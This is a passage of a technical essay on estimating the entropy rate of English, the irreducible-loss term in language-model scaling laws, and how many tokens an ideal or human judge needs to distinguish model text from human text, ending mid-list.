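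The Hutter Prize counts the decompression program, including any neural network's weights, as part of the compressed size. Without that rule, an entrant could store the whole file in the program and submit an empty compressed file. Researchers who use a pretrained language model don't usually count its weights, so the test text must be new to the model. As Brown and colleagues point out, a model built with knowledge of the test sample could give it a probability of one. Even limiting the model's vocabulary to the words in the sample would lower the loss, and the result would no longer be an upper bound on the entropy rate of English. The proof that a model can hardly ever beat the true probabilities by much on a long text assumes that the model was chosen without looking at that text.

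This condition is hard to check for models trained on much of the web. *Llamazip* (2025), a study of compression with Meta's LLaMA models, suggests using compression to detect whether a document was in the training data. It also reports that *LLMZip* (2023) needed 0.8426 bits per character for a document that LLaMA had probably not seen.

*Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) estimates the entropy rate of text without a trained model. Its estimator treats text as the output of a machine with a finite number of internal states, and gives 0.77 bits per character for Project Gutenberg books reduced to 27 symbols. This figure is an estimate, not an upper bound, and its accuracy depends on how closely prose resembles the output of such a machine.

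### Why nobody can certify a lower bound

Each better predictor lowers the upper bound on the entropy rate of human text, but no amount of text can establish a lower bound. Cover and Thomas illustrate this with the binary digits of √2 − 1, which pass most tests for randomness even though a short program can generate them all. Liu makes the same point with digits of π.

Suppose a source picks one of the first million positions in the decimal digits of π at random and prints the digits from there onwards. A predictor that doesn't recognise π will have a loss of about 2.303 nats per digit, the same as for rolls of a fair ten-sided die. But the source can produce only a million different texts, so the entropy of its text is at most 13.8 nats, however long the text is, and its entropy rate is zero. To show from the text alone that a source's entropy rate is above zero, a statistician would have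 to rule out every hidden rule of this kind.

The shortest description of a text is the smallest program that prints it. Liu explains why no general procedure can approach the length of that program from below. A computer can run all possible programs in parallel and record each shorter description it finds, so its estimate improves over time, but there is no general way to tell whether a still shorter program will finish later. The length of one text's shortest description is not the same as the entropy of a source, but the average of that length over texts from the source is approximately the entropy.

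We can put a lower bound on the entropy rate of human text if we assume something about its source. Suppose one character in every million is a digit from a lottery result that has not appeared anywhere before. Nothing earlier in the text helps to predict it, so each digit adds log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and the entropy rate is at least 3.3 millionths of a bit per character. This would show that the rate isn't zero, but the bound is far too low to show how close today's models are to the minimum possible loss.

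### Hilberg's conjecture

Shannon's data stop at 100 characters of context. In 1990 the German engineer Wolfgang Hilberg replotted them on logarithmic scales and saw no levelling off. According to Dębowski, he proposed that the entropy of a text of n characters grows as a power of its length:

H(n) ≈ B × n^β, with β about one half

The uncertainty about the next character then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and the entropy rate is zero. *Excess entropy in natural language* (2011) points out that the infinite text before each character would completely determine it, a kind of determinism that Dębowski calls dubious. The paper also notes that the evidence is thin, because Hilberg had only entropy estimates for lengths up to about 100. According to *Multiperiodic Processes* (2023), researchers generally suppose that the rate is positive, but the paper treats a zero rate as a serious possibility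 and studies the mathematics of sources that have one.

A relaxed version of the conjecture keeps the power law and adds a positive entropy rate h:

H(n) ≈ B × n^β + h × n

Dębowski finds this more reasonable. It implies that text shares an unlimited amount of information with what came before it, which a machine with finitely many states cannot reproduce. If this is right, the assumption behind the estimate of 0.77 bits is false, although the estimate could still be close to the true value.

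Large language models now let researchers measure the effect of much more than 100 characters of preceding text. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) measured how four models' average surprise depends on the amount of preceding text, using 30,000 long documents from C4, a public collection of web pages. At 100 characters, the average surprise lies within Shannon's bounds. It then keeps falling slowly, with no sign of levelling off at about 10,000 characters. The result is similar for English Wikipedia, but for poetry the average surprise seems to level off.

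The models' divergence may shrink as context grows, so a falling loss does not prove that the entropy is falling. When Scheibner and colleagues trained their own model, its predictions from short contexts soon stopped improving, while those from long contexts kept improving slowly. The loss at long contexts therefore depends partly on training. Two results suggest that the text itself is also responsible for the fall. Three of the four models agree almost perfectly beyond 1,000 characters, and Scheibner and colleagues found weak but measurable dependence across thousands of characters by counting pairs of characters at various distances, without using a language model. They also included dated BBC articles, which allow tests on text too recent to have been in the training data.

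The long decline may have the same cause as in the example of Ann and Bob, where the text gradually reveals its author. Scheibner and colleagues consider a hidden variable of this kind, which is shared by the whole document and which the model identifies more and more precisely. The curve would level off once the model had identified the variable well. Since the curve hasn't leveled off, they infer that the entropy left when it does must be less than half a bit per character, at least for some collections.

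Dębowski looks for long-range structure in repetitions instead. In a text from a typical finite-state source, the longest repeated string grows in proportion to the logarithm of the text's length. In English, French and German, it grows roughly as the cube of the logarithm. He proves that when repetitions grow this fast, the rate is zero for a different measure of uncertainty, one that gives the most weight to the most predictable passages. The ordinary entropy rate can still be positive.

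### Reading a limit from a finite curve

Even a perfect measurement of the uncertainty given up to 10,000 preceding characters would not determine the entropy rate. The table compares two invented curves, where N is the number of preceding characters. The first, (N/100)^−0.1, falls toward zero, while the second, 0.387 + 0.613 × (N/100)^−0.2, levels off at 0.387.

| Preceding characters | Falls to zero (bits) | Levels off (bits) |
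|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| 10,000 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.39 |

Between 100 and 10,000 characters the curves are never more than about 0.02 bits apart, but their limits differ by 0.39.

How much context it would take to get close to the entropy rate depends on β. Under the relaxed conjecture, the uncertainty exceeds the entropy rate by an amount proportional to n^(β−1). If β is one half, four times as much context halves the excess. But Dębowski describes a 2016 experiment that compressed up to 8 gigabytes of newspaper text and showed only that β is at most 0.884. At that value, halving the excess takes about 390 times as much context. *A Preadapted Universal Switch Distribution for Testing Hilberg's Conjecture* (2013) proposes a way to bound β from above but leaves bounding it from below as an open problem.

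Extrapolation can change an estimate greatly. In *Data Compression and Entropy Estimates by Non-sequential Recursive Pair Substitution*, Grassberger (2002) obtained 1.82 bits per character from Project Gutenberg texts, then extrapolated to infinitely long input. Liu gives the extrapolated value as 0.7 ± 0.2, less than half the original estimate. *Entropy estimation of symbol sequences* finds that its estimates converge especially slowly for written English and that those from finite texts are too high. For sources with an unlimited set of symbols, Kontoyiannis (2001) proves that no entropy estimator has a guaranteed rate of convergence without further assumptions. Another approach is to fit a curve to the losses of many language models and extrapolate to unlimited model size and training data, but this estimate also depends on choosing the right form of curve.

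### A proposed explanation for Shannon's figure

Most of these studies measure predictability without explaining it. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) try to derive a figure of about 1 bit per character from the way people organise a text. A story divides into a few main parts, each part into smaller ones, and so on down to single tokens. They had language models split 925 Reddit stories this way, into at most K pieces at each step, which turns each story into a tree.

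They then compared the trees with random ones. To build a random tree, they place K − 1 dividers among the N tokens of a text, with every arrangement equally likely, then divide each piece the same way. For fiction, K = 4 gives the closest match to the sizes of the real pieces. The entropy of such a random tree is about 2.5 nats per token, close to the loss of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on the same stories, 2.56 nats per token. At four characters per token, that loss is 0.92 bits per character.

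Zhong and colleagues chose K from the sizes of the pieces, not from the loss, so their choice didn't guarantee the match. The match also extends to other kinds of writing. The best K is 2 for children's stories written by AI, 3 for children's stories written by people, and 6 for modern poetry, and the language model's losses rise in the same order.

Even so, the tree can't be the main source of the uncertainty. It records only where the divisions fall, so changing a cat into a dog throughout a story usually wouldn't alter it. If the splitting follows a fixed rule, the entropy of the text is the entropy of its tree plus the remaining uncertainty about the words. The text's entropy is at most the model's loss, 2.56 nats per token. If the trees accounted for 2.5 nats of that, their shape alone would nearly determine every word. Real trees must therefore be considerably less random than the theory's,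 even though their pieces have similar sizes. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the theory doesn't model word choice, syntax or knowledge of the world, and that the trees may reflect how the language models that made them tend to divide text. The trend across genres is more convincing, since it suggests that writing with a more complex structure is harder to predict.

### What a single figure can mean

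Shannon noticed that his readers predicted newspapers, scientific writing and poetry somewhat less well than ordinary literary English. Scheibner and colleagues also find that language models have a much higher loss on poems than on web pages or Wikipedia, although they can't tell how much of the difference comes from the poems themselves and how much from the models' training data.

The published figures for English differ in more than genre:

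| Source | Text | Symbols | Bits per character | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon | One biography, 100 letters of context | 27 | 0.6 to 1.3 | Lower bound requires an ideal reader |
| Cover and King | 75 letters of the same biography | 27 | 1.25 to 1.34 | Upper bound |
| Brown and colleagues | 500 documents from 1961 | 95 | 1.75 | Upper bound |
| Liu, on the compression contests | Wikipedia with markup | All in the file | 0.86 to 0.90 | Upper bound |
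| *LLMZip* | One document | All in the file | 0.84 | Upper bound if the text was unseen |
| Zhong and colleagues | Reddit fiction | All in the text | 0.92 | Upper bound if the text was unseen |
| *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* | Project Gutenberg prose | 27 | 0.77 | Estimate that assumes a finite-state source |

The estimates in the table depend on the text and the length of the context, so they don't show steady progress towards one number. Removing punctuation lowers a text's total entropy but also leaves fewer characters to divide it by, so the entropy per character can rise or fall. Markup is easy to predict, so including it lowers the average. A longer context or a more predictable genre also lowers it.

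A mixed collection of text may have an entropy rate that none of its documents has. Suppose half the characters in a collection come from children's stories with a rate of 0.6 bits per character, and half from poetry with a rate of 1.2. The collection's rate is 0.9, but the rate measured on each document converges to either 0.6 or 1.2. A figure for "human text" is therefore an average over a stated collection, and a different mixture of genres would give a different figure.

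Dębowski argues that entropy estimates vary less between texts and languages than differences in vocabulary might suggest, but *Excess entropy in natural language* cites research in which the estimates depend heavily on the text. Even a small variation is large compared with the differences between language models. At 4.5 characters per token, 0.1 bits per character is 0.31 nats per token, almost four times the difference in loss between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on OpenAI's own code. The direct estimates of the entropy of English are therefore much too coarse to show how much of a recent model's loss is divergence, and none of them measures the entropy of that code.

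## Can scaling laws reveal the lowest possible loss?

The loss of language models tends to fall along a smooth curve as they get larger and train on more text. Researchers fit a formula, called a scaling law, to this curve and use it to predict the loss of models that nobody has trained yet. If the curve levels off above zero, the level it approaches is an estimate of the lowest possible loss. This estimate has an advantage over direct estimates of the entropy of English because it applies to the same text and tokens as the models' losses. Subtracting it from a model's loss gives an estimate of the KL divergence.

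### The fitted formula

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and described the final losses with one formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the other five numbers by fitting the formula to the observed losses. They obtained E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, with the loss in nats per token.

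In this formula, E is the loss of an ideal predictor that knows the true probabilities. The best possible model with N parameters has a loss A/N^α higher, because it is too small to represent those probabilities exactly. Training on only D tokens adds another B/D^β. As N and D grow without limit, only E, the irreducible term, remains. Hoffmann and colleagues write that E should correspond to the entropy of natural text.

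Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues had already made this reading explicit in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020). They fitted a constant plus a falling power law to the losses of models of images, video and maths problems. They took the constant as an estimate of the source's entropy and the rest, the reducible loss, as an estimate of the KL divergence. This reading assumes that a Transformer, the neural network design behind most language models, could match the source exactly if given unlimited data and then unlimited size.

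The clearest case is a set of photographs shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels, each of which takes 192 tokens. The fitted loss is 3.12 + (N/80)^−0.24 nats per token, where N is the number of model parameters. The second term is the reducible loss, which estimates the KL divergence. For a model with a billion parameters, it is about 0.020 nats per token, or 3.8 nats per image, compared with an irreducible loss of 599 nats per image. A second fit, to training compute instead of model size, gave an irreducible loss of 3.13 nats per token. That difference of 0.01 is 1.9 nats per image, half of the estimated divergence. For maths problems, the irreducible loss was 0.28 nats per token in the model-size fit and 0.14 in the compute fit, although a training setting may have distorted the latter.

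### Fits without an irreducible term

For language, Henighan and colleagues used a power law with no constant and wrote that they could not yet obtain a meaningful estimate of the entropy. They followed *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), in which the loss fell in proportion to N^−0.076 as the number of parameters, N, grew. Under this law, each doubling of N multiplies the loss by 0.95, so the loss would eventually approach zero. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the trend had to level off, since language has nonzero entropy, but they saw no sign of this in models of up to 1.5 billion parameters.

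Scaling laws with and without an irreducible term are hard to tell apart over a limited range of model sizes. The law from Hoffmann and colleagues, which includes the term, predicts that with unlimited data the loss falls from 2.46 nats per token at 100 million parameters to 2.04 at a billion. A pure power law with an exponent of 0.081, close to Kaplan's, passes through the same two points and stays within about 0.03 nats of the Hoffmann curve between them. At a trillion parameters, however, the Hoffmann law predicts 1.72 nats and the pure power law 1.17.

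Kaplan and colleagues proposed a rough figure for the entropy based on where two of their scaling laws cross. One law predicts loss from compute, and the other predicts it from the amount of training data. Because they expected training data to grow slowly with compute, the loss predicted from compute eventually falls below the loss predicted from data. The two predictions meet at about a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and 1.7 nats per token. Kaplan and colleagues conjectured that a model at this point has extracted all the reliable information in its text, which would make 1.7 nats an estimate of the entropy per token.

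The agreement with the later figure of 1.69 is probably a coincidence. The two estimates used different text and tokenizers, and Kaplan and colleagues called the crossing point highly uncertain. The crossing point also depends on their finding that extra compute should go mostly into larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that model size and training data should grow at about the same rate.

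### Four fits to the same experiments

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, checked the 1.69 estimate by recovering the data from a published chart. They read each model's size and compute from the position of its point, and its loss, to within about 0.01, from the point's colour. Fitting the same formula to 240 of these points gave E = 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03.

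They identified two problems with the original fit. The fitting program averaged the errors over all the models instead of summing them, so it stopped before finding the best constants; Hoffmann's team confirmed this. Hoffmann's paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 15% at 1.4 trillion tokens.

The table applies the different constants to Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built using their findings. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. All values are in nats per token.

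| Constants | E | Size term | Data term | Reducible loss | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, rounded | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.247 | 1.94 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.69 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 0.227 | 1.92 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 240 models | 1.82 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 0.157 | 1.97 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 245 models | 1.89 | 0.084 | 0.041 | 0.125 | 2.01 |

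The predicted losses differ by at most 5%, but the estimated divergence differs by a factor of two. The size term hardly changes. The fits differ in how much of the remaining loss they predict more training text would remove, and a smaller data term is mostly offset by a larger E. The last row restores five models, each trained on fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, that Besiroglu and colleagues had left out because the formula fit them poorly. Including them raises E by 0.07, more than twice its standard error, which covers only the chance variation in which models are in the sample.

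### Why the error grows near the minimum

The estimated divergence is the measured loss minus E, so if E is 0.03 too low, the estimated divergence is 0.03 too high, however good the model is. The relative error is 0.03 divided by the true divergence, so it grows as the model improves.

The standard error of E is 0.03 nats per token, which is less than 2% of E but a much larger share of the reducible loss. With the constants from the 240 models, Chinchilla's reducible loss is 0.157 nats per token, and the standard error is 19% of that. For a model with ten times as many parameters and ten times as much training text, the reducible loss would be 0.069, and the standard error would be 43% of it. With a hundred times as much of both, the reducible loss would be 0.030, the same size as the standard error.

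If a model had a loss of 1.80 on text from the same source, an E of 1.82 would be too high, because it would make the model's KL divergence negative, which is impossible. No measured loss can show that E is too low, because that would require a proven lower bound on the entropy.

### From compute to reducible loss

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, and it is roughly C = 6ND. A developer with a fixed budget can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. Choosing N and D to minimise the fitted loss makes both reducible terms shrink in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)). With the rounded constants from Hoffmann and colleagues, Liu obtains

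reducible loss = 1070/C^0.154 nats per token

For Chinchilla's compute, about 5.9 × 10²³ operations, this formula gives 0.234, a little below the 0.247 in the table. The difference comes partly from rounding and partly from Chinchilla's mix of size and data, which is not quite optimal under these constants. The same derivation with the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted to 240 models gives about 2710/C^0.178. Liu assumes that GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ operations and so estimates its reducible loss at 0.14 nats per token, but the second formula gives 0.08. Halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times as much compute under Liu's formula and about 49 times under the other. Neither estimate was measured on GPT-4, whose training data and tokenizer differ from Chinchilla's.

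The value of E doesn't affect the best choice of N and D, because adding a constant to the loss doesn't move its minimum. A scaling law can therefore give a good split of compute between model size and data even if its irreducible term is wrong. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, a 2025 reanalysis, found that the recommended split is fairly robust to changes in the inputs to the fit. The Direct Approach also needs the law's reducible loss to be accurate, because it uses that loss to measure how distinguishable a model is from a person. Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge that both the formula and its constants may be wrong, and that the law describes only one kind of model and one collection of text.

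To compare E with the direct estimates of entropy, Liu converts it to bits per character:

1.69 ÷ (4.5 × 0.693) = 0.54

The figure of 4.5 characters per token is for GPT-2's tokenizer on Wikipedia text, but the 1.69 comes from a different tokenizer and a mixture of texts. That mixture was 45% web pages, 30% books, 10% news, 10% text from the web collection C4, 4% code and only 1% Wikipedia. If the tokenizer averaged 4 characters per token on it, the result would be 0.61, and with 5 it would be 0.49. Liu notes that 0.54 is an outlier among his estimates, most of which are around 0.8, and that the estimates depend heavily on how well the tokenizer matches the text.

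Even a correct conversion would give only an average for the mixture. On the Pile, a collection of text from many sources, Chinchilla's loss is 0.667 bits per byte for web pages, 0.476 for US legal opinions and 0.337 for code. The last two are already below 0.54, although Hoffmann and colleagues warn that some of the test text may have been in the training data.

### What the irreducible term can contain besides entropy

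Models read a limited amount of context, and the ideal predictor in the derivation by Hoffmann and colleagues has the same limit. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, a 2026 paper, shows that the minimum loss under this limit is the average uncertainty over all positions in the context window. Kaplan and colleagues averaged over windows of 1,024 tokens, or about 4,400 characters of their text, but Scheibner and colleagues found that the average surprise was still falling at about 10,000 characters. An E fitted to short windows is therefore likely to be above the entropy rate, even if the fit is perfect.

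Extrapolating a model's loss to unlimited context doesn't remove the KL divergence from it. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model*, another 2026 paper, does this for four language models on the C4 web pages and gets limits between 0.71 and 0.84 bits per character. The entropy of the pages doesn't depend on the model, so at least some of the difference between these limits must come from the models or the fit.

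A whole family of models may also level off above the entropy. A model that predicts each word from the two before it can only reach the uncertainty that remains after two words, however much text it trains on. Modern models have no such obvious limit, but an extrapolation from earlier neural networks still came out too high. Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2018), in *Cross Entropy of Neural Language Models at Infinity*, extrapolated the losses of two kinds of network to infinite training data and infinite context and obtained 1.12 bits per character for English. They presented this as an upper bound, and Chinchilla's measured loss on web pages is indeed lower, at about 0.67 bits per byte.

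A fitted scaling law can include an irreducible term even when the loss could in theory reach zero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) fitted scaling laws to networks that compress and then reconstruct a language model's internal signals. A large enough autoencoder can reconstruct its input perfectly, so its loss should fall to zero, but the formula fitted much better with a constant term. The paper suggests that some of the signal has little structure and is learned extremely slowly. For random noise, the loss fell only as N^−0.04, where N is the autoencoder's size. At that rate, a thousandfold increase in size removes 24% of the loss, and a fit would include much of the rest in the irreducible term. Rare facts and unusual styles might have the same effect on fits for language models.

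Random material in the training text raises E too. Suppose one token in every hundred is drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 50,257, the size Kaplan and colleagues used, and the positions of these tokens are predictable. They contribute 0.01 × ln 50,257 = 0.108 nats per token to the loss of even a perfect model, nearly as much as the difference between the two main estimates of E. This is part of the training source's entropy, but it doesn't reflect how people write. Kaplan and colleagues use a similar thought experiment to argue that a model's distance from the minimum loss is a more meaningful measure than the loss itself.

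### The choice of curve

Theory provides little support for the exact form of the law. Hoffmann and colleagues cite theoretical results with exponents of about one half, but those results are for much simpler networks and for general training methods, and both of their own fitted exponents are lower. The 2026 paper *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* reports that the law describes Hoffmann's experiments well when fitted to all of them. When fitted only to the smaller models, the law predicts the losses of larger ones less accurately as the gap in compute widens.

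Other formulas let size and data interact instead of adding their effects, and a different formula will generally give a different E. *Skaling*, also from 2026, tests a formula with such an interaction. On a limited set of training runs, the formula's error on the most distant predictions was about a sixth of the standard law's, but on a fuller set the two were almost equally accurate.

The constants remain uncertain even if the formula is right. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs, including the one Besiroglu and colleagues recovered, and looked for other constants that fit the runs at least as well as those found by the standard method. They extrapolated each fit to 300 times the largest compute in the data. The most optimistic and most pessimistic fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute required to reach the same loss.

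Some of this spread arises because the standard method misses the best fit. But on artificial data, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two fits that were provably within 1% of the best possible score, yet differed by a factor of 75 in the required compute. For a simple law with one variable, they mapped all the nearly optimal constants and found that these form a long, curved region. Along this region, E and the other constants change together, while the fitted curve stays almost the same wherever there are data.

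### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has not narrowed the range. The most direct attempt, *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026), measured the losses of 77 public models on web pages from August 2026, which few of the models could have seen in training. It uses an irreducible term of 0.317 nats per byte, with a range from 0.260 to 0.334, and calls this uncertainty the most important limitation of its results.

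A token of this text averages about 4.8 bytes with the tokenizer of Qwen, one of the model families they tested, so the range is 1.25 to 1.60 nats per token. That is almost three times as wide as the gap between 1.69 and 1.82, though the levels aren't comparable because the text and tokenizers differ. Their figures imply a loss of about 0.42 nats per byte for Qwen2.5-32B, so its divergence could be from 0.08 to 0.16 nats per byte.

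Ravanbakhsh and colleagues show why a model's own uncertainty can't be used instead to measure the entropy of the text. A model is calibrated if the tokens it gives a 70% chance come next 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. The average entropy of a calibrated model's predictions equals its whole loss, which is the entropy of the text plus the KL divergence. For example, a model that ignores the context and always predicts the overall token frequencies is perfectly calibrated but a very poor model of text.

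Their method gives a lower bound on the divergence that doesn't depend on E. They train several models that differ only in their random starting point and the order of the data, average the models' log-probabilities at each position, and rescale the result so that the probabilities add up to one. The combined model has a lower loss than its members have on average. If two models each have a loss of 1.90 nats per token and their combination has 1.86, each must have a divergence of at least 0.04, because the combination's divergence can't be negative. The method can't measure the part of the divergence that all the members share, which would require an estimate of the entropy.

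## How many tokens does it take to tell a model from a person?

Published fits put the divergence of a model such as Chinchilla between about 0.12 and 0.25 nats per token. One way to interpret that number is to work out how much text a reader needs to tell whether a person or the model wrote it. Alan Turing proposed a contest of this kind in 1950, now called the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then decides which is the person.

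Liu simplifies the contest so that information theory can describe it. The judge receives a single stream of text and asks no questions. A fair coin flip determines whether the stream comes from the human source or the model. After each token, the judge either asks for another or gives a verdict.

### Wald's test

An ideal judge knows both distributions, so it can weigh each token by its log likelihood ratio:

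ln( p(token given context) / q(token given context) )

The ratio is positive if a person was more likely than the model to write that token, and negative if the model was. Because the probabilities of successive tokens multiply, the sum of these ratios over the first n tokens is

Sₙ = ln( p(x₁…xₙ) / q(x₁…xₙ) )

If a person and the model are equally likely to have written the text before any of it is read, Bayes' rule gives e^Sₙ as the odds that a person wrote it after n tokens. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) turned this into a procedure in which the tester sets two thresholds, adds each new token's term to the sum, and stops when the sum crosses either threshold. For odds of 10 to 1 in either direction, the thresholds are ln 10 and −ln 10, or ±2.303.

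Suppose the judge sees independent completions of "See you", one at a time, with the human and model probabilities from the three-word example. Each "tomorrow" adds ln(0.7/0.5), or 0.336, to the sum, each "later" subtracts 0.405 and each "soon" subtracts 0.693. If the completions are "tomorrow, tomorrow, soon, tomorrow", the sum is 0.336, then 0.673, then −0.020, then 0.316, and the judge is still far from being able to decide.

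The thresholds also limit how often the judge is wrong. Every text that ends in the verdict "human" is at least ten times as probable under p as under q. Summed over all such texts, this means that model text is at most a tenth as likely as human text to get that verdict. The same argument applies to the other threshold. If the sum always stopped exactly on a threshold, the judge would be wrong one time in 11 on either kind of text. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that, for independent observations, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

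### From divergence to tokens

On human text, the average log likelihood ratio per token is the divergence D(p‖q), by definition. The sum therefore drifts upward by that amount per token. Wald's identity says that the average sum at the moment of stopping equals the drift times the average number of tokens read. The sum stops at 2.303 in ten cases out of 11 and at −2.303 in the other, which averages 1.884, so

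average number of tokens ≈ 1.884 / divergence

Liu uses a simpler rule, ln(10)/divergence, which ignores wrong verdicts and gives a token count about a fifth higher. Barnett and Besiroglu derive the fuller version for any confidence level, but one of their two printed formulas has a sign error that would make the number of tokens negative.

| Divergence (nats per token) | Liu's rule, 10-to-1 odds | Fuller formula, 10-to-1 odds | Fuller formula, 99-to-1 odds |
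|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 16 | 13 | 32 |
| 0.08 | 29 | 24 | 56 |
| 0.023 | 100 | 82 | 196 |
| 0.001 | 2,303 | 1,884 | 4,503 |

The first two rows are the estimates for GPT-4 from the two sets of scaling-law constants. At a divergence of 0.14 nats per token, an ideal judge needs about 16 tokens, the length of a short sentence. At 0.023 it needs about 100, a short paragraph. Halving the divergence doubles the number of tokens needed. If the model is a perfect replica, the sum stays at zero and the judge can never decide.

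Wald's identity in this form assumes that observations are independent and identically distributed, and successive tokens don't meet that assumption. Barnett and Besiroglu instead treat language as stationary and ergodic, and use the limit for long texts. That limit is a poor guide to the first 16 tokens of a document, where the model has almost no context and its divergence may be well above or below the average.

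The evidence also varies a great deal between texts. If the model is close to the source at every token, the variance of each token's log likelihood ratio is about twice the divergence. At 0.023 nats per token, the sum after 100 tokens averages 2.3 with a standard deviation of 2.1. If the judge read all 100 tokens without stopping early, about one human text in seven would have a negative sum and so look more likely to come from the model. The stopping time also varies widely, with an average of 82 tokens and a standard deviation of roughly 62.

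### When the model is the author

On text that the model writes, the sum drifts downward at a rate equal to the reverse divergence D(q‖p). Pretraining loss doesn't measure this rate, because it is averaged only over human text. The reverse divergence is the average surprisal of the model's text under the human distribution, minus the entropy of that text. A developer can estimate the entropy by sampling text from the model and averaging its surprisal under the model, but computing the first term requires the true human probabilities.

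Liu assumes that the two divergences are nearly equal when the model is close to the human source. This works well in the three-word example, where the divergences are 0.085 and 0.092 nats for the model above, and 0.0227 and 0.0241 nats for the better model with probabilities 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15. If every ratio q/p is close to one, both divergences are approximately half the average squared relative error, so they are nearly equal. But a small average divergence doesn't ensure that every ratio is close to one.

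A model could copy the human source exactly, except that one token in a hundred is a garbled string that people write once in a million tokens. Its only error on human text would be giving every ordinary token 1% too little probability, so the divergence would be 0.010 nats per token. The reverse divergence would be 0.082, eight times as large, because each garbled token is strong evidence that the model wrote the text.

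The token formula also fails in this example because it assumes that the sum stops close to a threshold. Ordinary tokens slowly push the sum towards "human", and a single garbled token then moves it by −9.2, far past the threshold. An ideal judge needs about 90 tokens of the model's text on average, but Liu's rule gives 229 with the ordinary divergence and 28 with the reverse one. *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* objects to the same assumption because a model's output might be almost indistinguishable from a person's apart from infrequent clear tells, such as badly drawn hands in AI images.

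### Judges who are not ideal

Barnett and Besiroglu define a model's k-performance, relative to a particular judge, as the average number of samples the judge needs to distinguish the model reliably from a human expert. A sample can be a token or any other unit of behaviour. If a grandmaster needs 250 moves on average to tell a chess program from another grandmaster, the program's k-performance is 250, and most games end before the grandmaster can decide. (Their forecasts of AI progress rest on this number.)

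For an ideal judge, k-performance follows from the divergence. To extend this to people, Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a human judge divides every log likelihood ratio by a slowdown factor s. At a divergence of 0.023, a judge with a slowdown factor of 10 would need about 1,000 tokens, while the ideal judge needs 100. In their second interpretation, the judge notices only a fraction 1/s of the evidence but weighs that part correctly. They treat the two interpretations as interchangeable because the judge's average update is the same in both.

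The two kinds of judge nevertheless differ in accuracy. The first reads all the evidence correctly but is underconfident. With s = 10, this judge reports odds of 10 to 1 only when the true odds reach 10 billion to one, and so is almost never wrong. The second is wrong about once in 11 times, like the ideal judge, but has to read ten times as much text. *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* objects that people of the first kind could notice their slowness, estimate it and correct for it. The review suggests that people may also have an error rate, meaning that they sometimes take evidence for one side as evidence for the other, in which case reading more text might not help them.

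Barnett and Besiroglu propose an experiment to measure the slowdown factor. Volunteers reveal a text one word at a time by pressing a key, and stop when they are 90% confident that it is human or artificial. They get plenty of practice, and earn rewards for speed and for being right about 90% of the time. The factor is the number of words they need divided by the number an ideal judge would need. Repeating the experiment with different models and texts would test Barnett and Besiroglu's prediction that the factor is constant. The reward for calibration should discourage underconfidence, so the factor would mostly measure evidence that people miss or misread.

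Calculating the ideal judge's performance is the harder half of the experiment, because it requires the human probabilities or at least the divergence. Liu gives the example of "technically fork", a possible phrase whose human probability is hard to estimate because it may never occur in the corpus. An estimate based on a scaling law would carry over that law's uncertainty, which is a factor of two for Chinchilla. Liu proposes replacing the human source with a second language model, or with the same model at a different sampling temperature (a setting that makes its choices more or less random), so that the experimenter knows both distributions exactly. However, the resulting factor would describe how well people tell two models apart, and people may be better or worse at recognising human writing.

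Epoch polled its own staff instead of taking a measurement. According to Liu, the poll led to a distribution with a median of 53.1, a 15th percentile of 9.84 and an 85th percentile of 290. (Liu writes that the original paper contains no estimate, but a figure caption in that paper gives almost the same percentiles.) If GPT-4's divergence is 0.14 nats per token, the median implies that a person needs about 870 tokens to reach 10-to-1 odds, and the two percentiles imply 160 and 4,800. Uncertainty about the judge is therefore far larger than uncertainty about the divergence.

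### An estimate from "Human or Not?"

Liu also tries to infer the factor from an online game. *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) reports results from the game's first month, in which more than 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with another person or a bot and then guessed which it was. Messages were limited to 100 characters, and each side usually sent four or five. Players guessed correctly in 68% of games overall, 73% when the partner was human and 60% when it was a bot.

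Liu's inference has four steps:

1. Each side writes about 30 to 50 tokens in a game.
2. Players are right 60% to 70% of the time, which corresponds to odds of 6 to 4 or 7 to 3, or a log likelihood ratio of 0.41 to 0.85.
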